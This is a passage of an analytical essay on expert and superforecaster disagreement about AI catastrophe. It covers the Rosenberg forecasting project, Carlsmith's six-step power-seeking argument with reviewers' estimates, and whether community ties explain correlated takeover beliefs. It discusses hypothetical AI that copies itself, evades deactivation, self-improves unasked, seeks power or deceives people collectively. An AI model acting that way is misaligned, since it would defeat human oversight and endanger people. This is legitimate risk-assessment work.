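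In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance to catastrophe and a 35% chance to AI learning to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI does learn this, her probability of catastrophe rises to 28%; if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives this question a score of 0.0045. A question whose answer settled whether a catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this one would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average.

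That is a good score by the project's standards. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the concerned group's best was worth 2.4% to its median member, and the sceptics' best was worth 1.15% to theirs. Each asked whether people the group already trusted would change their minds, meaning well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

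The researchers also measured how much the answer to each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned forecaster. The question that narrowed it most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In the median pair, the sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned forecaster put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned forecaster's probability would rise to 30.5%; otherwise it would fall to 19.4%. The sceptic's would stay near 0.2% either way. Since both thought a positive finding unlikely, the expected gap shrank by about one percentage point, or 5%.

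### Speed, control and a single winner

Several of the questions concern a fast takeoff or loss of control. The table gives each group's median probability for the event and its median probability of catastrophe if the event happened. Without assuming any of these events, the median probability of catastrophe was 25% for the concerned group and about 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if so: concerned | Catastrophe if so: sceptics |
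|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for the best results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within one month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI and deploys it, by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |
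| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs, before 2030 | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The two groups agreed about how good AI would be at coding, and the sceptics expected it to be better at mathematics than the other group did. Their estimates differed by factors of five to twenty-five on sudden gains, unauthorised self-improvement, escape and explosive growth. Nearly everyone thought the hundredfold gain would be a bad sign, and both groups tended to treat it as evidence that AI could improve itself. This fits the common-cause explanation, since one group tends to accept several claims that the other tends to reject.

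The published ranges allow a rough estimate of the correlation between forecasts of explosive growth and of catastrophe. Everyone in the concerned group gave explosive growth a higher probability (15% to 75%) than any sceptic did (0.1% to 11.2%), and the same was true of catastrophe. If we rank all 22 people on both questions, the rankings must correlate at about 0.5 or more, whatever the order within each group. If the answers were unrelated within the groups, the correlation would be about 0.75.

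The correlation is high largely because the researchers left out people with middling views. It would probably be lower in a broader sample. It also doesn't show whether views of intelligence fully explain the link between one belief and another, because nobody asked the 22 forecasters about intelligence directly.

Some individuals also held unusual combinations of beliefs. One member of the concerned group thought a form of AI self-improvement was likely but not very dangerous. This forecaster gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% if that happened and 6% if it didn't, or 9% overall.

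The concerned group also split on the growth question. Six of the eleven would be less worried after a year of 15% growth, and five would be more worried. Their split resembles the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If Yudkowsky is right that growth will look ordinary until the day everyone dies, a year of explosive growth would suggest that the world was on a different path. One participant reasoned similarly, saying his estimate of the risk would fall to perhaps 25% if humanity got through such a year. Others took rapid growth as a sign that dangerous systems were coming. People who agree that AI is very risky can therefore expect quite different takeoffs.

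None of the questions were about whether one company, state or AI would pull far ahead of the rest. The subject came up only when participants summarised the best arguments on each side. A concerned participant, giving what they considered one of the best reasons for doubt, wrote that most stories of AI killing everyone require the AI to be much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. The participant added that if progress were smooth, many AIs of similar ability might have good reason to preserve the existing order. Christiano and Byrnes dispute this argument that gradual progress would lead to many competing actors.

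### Centuries of difference

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

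This difference is the closest the project came to measuring takeoff speed. The sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Their median probability that people would develop such AI but not deploy it widely by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The sceptics' reasons include expectations about cost and politics as well as doubts about what general intelligence can do, so the 405-year gap isn't purely a disagreement about technology.

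The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which added the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Median probability that AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

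Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts are fairly close. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. But the agreement depends on including outcomes much milder than extinction, and on forecasts centuries ahead, which nobody has a tested record of making.

The two camps disagreed most about AI acting on its own. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, which differ by a factor of only about 17. If the sceptics had doubted only that AI would be powerful enough, they would have had similar reason to dismiss both dangers. Much of the dispute is therefore probably about what goals an AI would have,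 which the compact view of intelligence doesn't settle.

### Base rates and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group thought base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, were a poor guide to something so new.

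Both sides described the future as a long chain of conditions but disagreed about which outcome needed the chain. The sceptics asked how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group asked how many would have to go right for it to survive. One participant called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance. If all five are necessary for extinction, its probability is about 3%. If all five are necessary for survival, extinction has a probability of about 97%. Breaking the problem into steps therefore doesn't settle anything until people agree on the default. (Superforecasters also judged one such chain, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument, in a separate study.)

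The disagreement about base rates may depend partly on how people view intelligence. The concerned group also used historical precedent, noting that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. This comparison holds only if AI's intelligence gives it the kind of power that human intelligence gave us. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool like the internet will choose less destructive precedents. So the compact view could lead people to reject the sceptics' base rates, though people who already distrusted base rates might also find the compact view more appealing.

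Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the groups had different ways of thinking. One said the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, and so could be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign.

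Asking the same 22 people about an unrelated dispute could test the first reader's point, and the researchers list something similar as future work. The third reader's point is reasonable but relies heavily on superforecasters' records on much shorter-term questions. In one forecasting project that the researchers cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

The project identified four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A person's view of intelligence bears on the first and perhaps the third, but not on the second or fourth.

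### How the early forecasts turned out

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked, and AI has progressed faster than either group expected. In 2022 the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts predicted 2030, but it happened in 2025.

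According to an automatically generated summary on Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3%, and the experts were 2.5 times more accurate on tests of AI ability. The summary is a weak source for the exact ratio, but the Olympiad dates also suggest that the experts were closer.

The superforecasters' mistake about an Olympiad medal counts against their judgement of how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will seek power or cause extinction, because the two camps in the 2023 project already agreed about coding, and the sceptics would barely have changed their forecasts of catastrophe if AI had solved a famous mathematical problem.

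The Forecasting Research Institute also asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters for predictions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Unlike the 2022 medians, these forecasts could show whether the people who worry most about AI also worry most about the other dangers, if the same people answer on all three subjects.

Evidence on the 2023 groups' biggest disagreement will come slowly. If evaluators haven't found by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, the median concerned forecaster's probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%.

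## Carlsmith's six-step argument as judged by reviewers and superforecasters

The 2022 and 2023 projects mostly published group medians, but responses to Joe Carlsmith's work on AI risk make it easier to see how each person's answers fit together. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the danger into six steps and gave a probability for each. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then asked other people to do the same, and nine of them published a figure for every step.

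### Six conditional steps

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
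|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4 | Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
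| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The 40% for step 5 is the chance that humanity loses power after AI has already done damage worth about six Hurricane Katrinas. Multiplying the six figures therefore gives the chance that every step comes true, even if the steps are related. Carlsmith's product is about 5%. He wrote that this estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

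None of the six steps is a claim about a fast takeoff, a single dominant actor or a decisive strike. Carlsmith distinguished five things people mean by a dramatic takeoff and assumed none of them: rapid progress, progress much faster than past trends suggest, one actor far ahead of the rest, explosive feedback from AI doing research, and one system repeatedly improving itself. He pointed out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans as a whole, even though no single human rules the world. Many competing AIs could leave people in the same position.

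Carlsmith thought speed matters for step 5. If AI improves quickly, people have less time to learn from early failures, and a lead of a few months is worth more. A reviewer's opinion about takeoff speed can therefore affect their answers even though no question mentions it.

### The reviewers' figures

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the comments of twelve reviewers, with his replies and a table of their estimates. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every step. The table below lists their probabilities and Carlsmith's, in percent, with the product of each person's six.

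| Person | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
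| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| **Average** | 62.2 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 84.9 | 10.6 |

The other three reviewers left out at least one step. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, put the overall probability above 77%, the philosopher David Wallace put it at 2%, and an anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%. Soares's estimate is nearly four million times that of Thorstad, another philosopher.

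The reviewers are not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and another reviewer, an economist, declined to publish their review. All the reviewers had read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Of the 54 figures the nine reviewers gave, eight are identical to his, including three of Aschenbrenner's. Some matches would happen by chance, because people like round numbers. The reviews arrived over about two years, Lifland's in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023, so some reviewers had seen more AI progress than others.

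Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his probabilities for the six steps. The table uses the product for everyone so that all the totals are calculated the same way.

### Background views behind several answers

Some reviewers explained that one opinion had influenced their answers to several steps. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave low probabilities to the last two steps. Carlsmith's table summarises his view that correction (noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it) is "relatively easy absent foom or long-term correlated deception".

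Aschenbrenner argued that competition already restrains powerful agents with bad or selfish aims. His examples were China and Amazon. He expected a misaligned AI to face many other AIs, and a navy that could intercept its shipments of chips. He thought an AI could escape these restraints if it leapt ahead of everyone, or if many AIs deceived people together for years. He agreed that if someone in a garage could suddenly build such a system in today's world, "we are doomed". Byrnes later defended a similar scenario.

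Carlsmith replied that his argument needs neither a leap nor a single winner. He imagined powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while people, unable to compete with any of them, lost power. He also expected the AIs' failures to be correlated, because if nobody has worked out how to give them safe aims, every developer will be building unsafe systems.

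Carlsmith's reply weakens the comparison with China and Amazon, because both depend on people and neither is far more intelligent than its rivals. But he also conceded that weaker AIs might help people control stronger ones. The time available for this depends largely on the speed of takeoff, so the two men may still disagree about step 5 because they expect different speeds.

Aschenbrenner later became one of the few people in this debate to move visibly from doubting a leap to expecting one. He argued that trends in computing power and software pointed to AI able to do any remote job by about 2027, and to vastly superhuman AI about a year later. At the same time, he came to expect that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which by his own 2021 reasoning should make correction much harder. His argument relied on trends in existing methods, as *AI 2027* does, and did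 not require an undiscovered simple algorithm.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares wrote that much of his thinking revolved around decisive strategic advantage. He thought the main obstacle to gaining one was the quality of an AI's thinking, since an AI with an internet connection could hire people and order materials. He also expected the value of thinking to jump as its quality rose. For example, he wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

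Soares thought few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he expected progress to skip past that range of ability. This makes step 5 very likely once step 4 has happened. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and had been considering a higher probability for step 5. According to a summary of Soares's replies, the underlying disagreement might be about whether general AI would "hit the Earth like a hammer". This property, called power in the compact view, also seems to shape Soares's view of warnings, since he expected few small disasters that people could learn from.

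But Soares gave other reasons for his high probabilities on the earlier steps. He expected organisations to use AI systems with obvious flaws, and he cited the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence that governments don't learn from disasters. Someone could share his low opinion of institutions and still expect a slow takeoff with many competing AIs, as Christiano does in his "whimper" scenario.

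Soares suggested that if the first steps of such an argument come true, there is probably "some underlying force driving a correlation between all the stages". Carlsmith agreed and named as candidates a "fast/concentrated take-off", general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He distinguished links between events from links between reasons for belief. For example, how hard it is to give AI safe aims probably doesn't depend on when AI arrives. But if one person predicted both, and the first prediction came true, we would have a reason to trust the second.

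Carlsmith explained his disagreement with Soares differently. He was a little more optimistic about many separate things, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of takeoff and the competence of institutions, "and this adds up". The same pair of estimates could therefore come from one large disagreement or several small ones.

Garfinkel, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also disagreed partly because he expected that work such as designing a space station, which now involves thousands of people, would still involve many separate systems. He thought the difference between such a network and one unified AI might be "really significant". For a network, comparisons with human evolution would be less useful and comparisons with institutions more so, and keeping people involved would be a more promising safeguard. A reviewer who held this view, which resembles Drexler's,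 could give low probabilities for steps 3, 4 and 5 without having any opinion about how quickly AI will improve.

### Multiplying averages and averaging products

Averaging the ten reviewers' answers to each step and multiplying the six averages gives a probability of about 5.6% for the whole argument. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the ten products gives about 10.6%. These results, and the others below, are arithmetic on the reviewers' published figures and are worth rechecking before use.

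The gap has a simple mathematical explanation. For any two steps A and B:

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B)

Here E means the average over the ten people. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of each person's difference from the mean on A multiplied by their difference from the mean on B. It is positive when people who give a high figure for one step tend to give a high figure for the other. If it is zero, the two methods give the same result.

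The average estimates for steps 3 and 5 are 0.510 and 0.520, which multiply to 0.265. Multiplying each person's two estimates first and then averaging the products gives 0.334. The difference, 0.069, is the covariance. Kokotajlo adds to it because he is 24 points above average on step 3 and 43 above on step 5. Thorstad also adds to it because he is about 51 points below average on both.

With six steps, the group can apply the identity repeatedly, treating everything multiplied so far as A and the next step as B.

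| Steps multiplied | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 and 2 | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| 1 to 5 | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 to 6 | 5.6% | 10.6% |

After two steps, the average of the products is slightly lower than the product of the averages, because the people who were most confident that APS systems would arrive by 2070 tended to see weaker incentives to build them. The software engineer, for example, gave 90% to step 1 and 50% to step 2. By far the largest part of the final gap comes from step 5, where people judge whether humanity could correct a serious failure.

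The average of the products gives more weight at step 5 to people who thought the first four steps were likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought them fairly likely, so they contribute 54% of the group's average probability for those steps, while Thorstad contributes almost nothing. This weighting puts the group's answer to step 5 at about 71%, compared with a plain average of 52%. If the first four steps did come true, it would be reasonable to give more weight to the people who had expected them, but the product of the averages weights everyone equally at every step.

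With so few people, one of them can change the result a great deal.

| Group | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Without Kokotajlo | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| All ten plus Soares | 7.4% | 15.9% |

The last row uses six figures that Soares chose off the cuff in his comments, which multiply to 69%. The average of the products is higher in every row, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1 when the two most worried reviewers are left out. Any method of pooling these forecasts has to account for the fact that people's answers to the steps are related.

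Steps 3 and 5 have a correlation of about 0.91 among the ten people, or 0.87 without Thorstad, and no other pair of steps reaches 0.65. These figures don't show why steps 3 and 5 are related. If opinions about takeoff speed were the main link, step 4 should also correlate strongly with step 5, since both depend on whether people have time to react. Their correlation is only about 0.25. Much of this weakness comes from the software engineer, who gave 10% to step 4 because they expected people to learn from early warnings, but gave 90% to step 5.

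Opinions about AI's aims may explain the stronger link better. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power, and Garfinkel found this part of the report the least convincing. Someone who doubts that AIs will want power has reason to give low figures for both step 3 and step 5, however fast the takeoff. Kokotajlo suggested another link, writing that much of the optimism about AI depends on warnings arriving in time. A general habit of giving high or low numbers could also produce a positive covariance. Ten people are too few to separate these explanations.

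The steps can also be read in different ways. Garfinkel asked whether a world like Hanson's emulation economy would count as humanity losing power in step 5. Carlsmith said it would depend on whether the brain emulations count as human and on how deliberately people had chosen that world. Reviewers who read step 5 differently would give different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

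### The superforecasters' medians

Good Judgment, a company that organises teams of superforecasters, later put Carlsmith's questions to 21 of them. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The questionnaire also included a question on whether multiplying the probabilities of several steps had pushed their estimates too low.

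| Step | Carlsmith in 2021 | Superforecasters' median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as an overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps, which multiply to about 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three steps multiply to 0.5% for them and about 25% for him. As Carlsmith pointed out, their answer to step 6 is partly a moral judgement, because it depends on how good a future run by AIs would be. But even without step 6, their medians imply only about a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power, so most of the gap comes from disagreement about whether people could prevent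 or contain a failure.

The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%. This gap is not further evidence of positive covariance, because the identity applies only to averages. For Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who gave complete estimates, the six medians multiply to about 8.9%, while the median of the ten products is 4.3%. Here the gap runs in the opposite direction, even though the same answers gave a positive covariance.

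This happens because several reviewers gave a low figure to just one or two steps, and not always the same ones. The software engineer's 10% for step 4 cut that reviewer's product to 2.3%, and Aschenbrenner's 25% for step 1 and 20% for step 5 helped to cut his to 0.5%. How low these figures are barely affects the median for each step. Multiplying the medians therefore gives the estimate of a hypothetical reviewer who is not unusually doubtful about any step.

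The superforecasters may also have reached their overall estimates without multiplying, and the difference between 1% and 0.2% isn't enough to tell whether they did. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from such AI out of human control. Multiplied, these give about 2.4%, though over a period 130 years longer. Good Judgment's individual figures are public, so an analyst could calculate the covariances directly. To connect them to takeoff, the analyst would also need each person's probabilities for a leap in AI ability and a single winner, which Carlsmith's six questions don't cover.

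## Shared reasoning or shared community as the source of agreement

A reviewer of Carlsmith's report whose answers to several steps fit together may have reasoned to all of them from one opinion, or may have adopted them from other people in the same community.

Some people may hold the compact view of intelligence and infer from it that a fast takeoff, a dominant actor and a decisive strike are likely. Others may have learned these three claims about takeover together from the same writers, forums, funders and employers, perhaps along with the compact view. Either process would make the claims occur together, so a correlation alone can't show which process produced it.

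### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If people reason from one view | If people learn the claims from one community |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same view of intelligence | Accepting one claim no longer predicts accepting another | It still does |
| People who never met the community | Those with the compact view reach all three claims by themselves | Few or none reach all three |
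| A change of mind about intelligence | All three claims become less likely together | The claims stay, perhaps with new reasons |
| Matters unrelated to intelligence | No unusual agreement | Agreement on ethics, charity and other topics |
| Who introduced a person to the subject | Makes no difference once we know her view of intelligence | Predicts which claims she accepts |

The two processes can also work in sequence. A student might read Bostrom's book in a university group, become convinced that intelligence is compact, and then work out the three claims for herself. Her view of intelligence would have a social origin, but the claims would still follow from it and pass the screening-off test. So the test can show whether people got the claims directly from a community, but not where they got their view of intelligence.

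The most useful people to study are insiders who reject the compact view and outsiders who accept it. Christiano, an insider who rejects it, has argued with Yudkowsky for years on the same websites and before the same readers, and still thinks a gradual takeoff with many competing AIs is more likely. Clarke's specialists in AI safety and governance also disagreed widely about how a catastrophe would come about. If belonging to the community were enough to make someone adopt all three claims, these people should have agreed much more. The community does seem to share the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

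Smaller circles inside the community might still pass on their own versions. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that people of his generation who trained at Oxford nearly all accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. He thought students at each university had found the local arguments especially persuasive because people they knew and admired had presented them.

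Research institutes show a similar pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, expect a superhuman AI to defeat everyone. MacAskill and Davidson, who write for Forethought, expect rapid progress but think that whether anyone becomes dominant depends a good deal on politics. The pattern at the institutes is weaker evidence that colleagues influence one another, since people often join an institute because they already agree with it, while few students choose a university for its position on analytic truths.

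### How the community recruits and teaches

The most direct study of these networks is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examined four activities that hold the community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

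They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The same community has then shaped what she reads, what career she chose and what she considers good research.

Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that recruits came mostly from a few subjects, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and read much the same books. The community was not very big when she and her colleagues began their research in 2022, but philanthropies and technology billionaires funded it well. Members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes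 a code of conduct for the field, cites a heavy reliance on trust and reputation as another of the study's findings. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, a publication about AI, similarly suggests that researchers who left academia's drawbacks behind may have lost some of its strengths too.

Longtermism is the best available example of agreement on an unrelated matter. The moral importance of people who will live in a million years has no bearing on how the cortex learns, yet longtermism and a particular view of cortical learning are both common in this community, which fits the community explanation. But anyone who cares about the distant future has a good reason to study human extinction, and so may have been a longtermist before meeting anyone in AI safety. MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, doesn't accept all three claims, so longtermism may be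 associated more with concern about AI in general than with expecting a sudden takeover.

The study is a limited test of beliefs, mainly because Ahmed's team studied how the community sustains itself and didn't measure what individual members think about takeoff. Ahmed said in the interview that her team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Researchers who start from one funder's grants will find people with connections to one another, and may miss people who worry about AI but never applied. Ahmed is also a critic of the field and described the public interest in it as "hype". The forums also spread objections, such as the detailed criticisms of Byrnes's computing estimates, which came from readers on the same site.

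To find out whether people's beliefs depend on who introduced them to the subject, researchers would need to record both. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism through someone they knew, 13.5% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% through a book, article or blog post. Personal contact is a common route into the wider movement, though many of its members don't work on AI. If people who came through friends accepted all three claims more often than people who came through books, and the two groups had the same view of intelligence, that would be good evidence for social transmission.

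### Early statements and later outsiders

People worried about machines taking control long before there was an AI safety community or an internet forum where they could have learned the idea. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe in which increasingly efficient machines would come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Turing had suggested something similar in 1951, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

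The early arguments of Turing, Wiener and Good are good evidence that thoughtful people can arrive at the separate ideas without a movement to teach them. They are much weaker evidence that people arrive at the full combination this way, since Wiener's warning was about control and Good's argument was about speed. The three men's thinking was also not entirely independent, as Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker.

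Everyone discussed so far who reached all three claims already knew the debate. Byrnes found his main evidence in neuroscience, but he borrows terms such as "free energy" from Yudkowsky and Christiano. Soares wrote a book with Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* comes close to making all three claims, had been writing about Christiano's and Bostrom's ideas for years.

This seems to favour the community explanation, but outsiders who reach these conclusions soon join the community. Someone who decided alone that a sudden AI takeover was likely would look for others who agreed, quickly find the forums, and perhaps apply for a job. Any later survey would count that person as a member. A proper test would need dated statements of what people believed before they met the community, such as old essays, emails or application forms.

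### When people change their minds

If several beliefs follow from a single view, they should change when that view changes. Aschenbrenner doubted a rapid leap to superintelligence in 2021, but later came to expect both the leap and a decisive military advantage. These two beliefs changed together, as we would expect if they came from shared reasoning. But he argued from trends in computing power and software, so his case is better evidence for a direct link from the speed of the leap to the military advantage than for a common cause of both.

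Yudkowsky's case points the other way, since even after his concession about deep learning he remains sure that a superhuman AI would win. A critic could say he kept the claim after the reason for it was gone. In his defence, he never relied on a single reason, and the later book gives more weight to what an AI would want. The concession also made general AI look nearer, which gave him little reason to worry less.

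Kokotajlo's case is the most awkward, because he withdrew his 2019 argument for a single dominant project, but *AI 2027* reaches much the same outcome by a different argument. We'd expect this either if he got the conclusion from the people around him and looked for reasons afterwards, or if he was right to suspect something and needed several attempts to explain it. He published his own correction within months, which counts somewhat in his favour.

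We can separate these possibilities better by asking people in advance what would change their minds, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with their two camps. If someone says a certain discovery would make all three claims unlikely, but still believes all three after that discovery, they didn't believe the claims for the reason they gave.

### How selection can create a correlation

How people come to answer surveys about AI risk can create or hide correlations in the results, even if nobody influences anyone.

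In the imaginary group described earlier, 45% accept each claim and the claims are unrelated, so 9% accept all three and 17% accept none. If an organiser who wants a lively debate invites only people who accept all three or none, everyone in the room who accepts one claim will accept the others. The correlation will be perfect, entirely because of who was invited. The 2023 project brought together two opposed groups in roughly this way, though it chose them for their forecasts of catastrophe.

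A different rule has the opposite effect, making members who accept one claim less likely to accept another. Suppose people join the field if they accept at least one of the claims, since each is a reason to worry. Only the 17% who accept none stay away. Among members who accept a fast takeoff, 45% also accept a decisive strike. Among members who reject a fast takeoff, the figure is 65%, because they must have accepted another claim to join.

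Clarke's respondents worked at organisations concerned with AI safety and governance, so something like this second rule may have applied to them. If so, the weak correlations among their answers might understate how strongly the beliefs correlate in the wider public. The two rules bias correlations in opposite directions, so a researcher who doesn't know how people entered a sample can't tell how much selection has raised or lowered the correlations in it.

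### The sceptics' shared habits

The same tests apply to people who doubt that AI will take over. Forecasting projects selected superforecasters for their forecasting skill, and most of them share the habits that go with it, such as starting from base rates. In the 2022 tournament, they gave low estimates for every cause of extinction. Their agreement therefore extends beyond AI, as longtermism does among people who expect a takeover.

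It is fair to ask whether the superforecasters who misjudged the Olympiad medal have since reconsidered the rest of their forecast, but they could reasonably answer that the medal was never their reason for doubting a catastrophe.

Authors at machine learning conferences share a profession, a set of employers and a training. In Field's survey, the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Perhaps they would have been worried if they had known the arguments better. Or perhaps they looked at the arguments briefly, were unimpressed, and saw no reason to learn the vocabulary. Critics who work on AI ethics, as Ahmed does, concentrate on present harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests from face recognition, and they also tend to work with people who share their concerns.

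Some agreement among sceptics looks more independent. Hanson and the 2023 sceptics both doubt a sudden takeover by one AI, but they disagree sharply about economic growth. Hanson thinks the economy might come to double every month, while the median sceptic thought even a single year of 15% growth very unlikely by 2070. They can hardly have copied their doubts from a common source. At least one of them is badly wrong about growth, but their agreement about takeover is better evidence than agreement between two superforecasters who started from the same base rate.

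### When many opinions count as one

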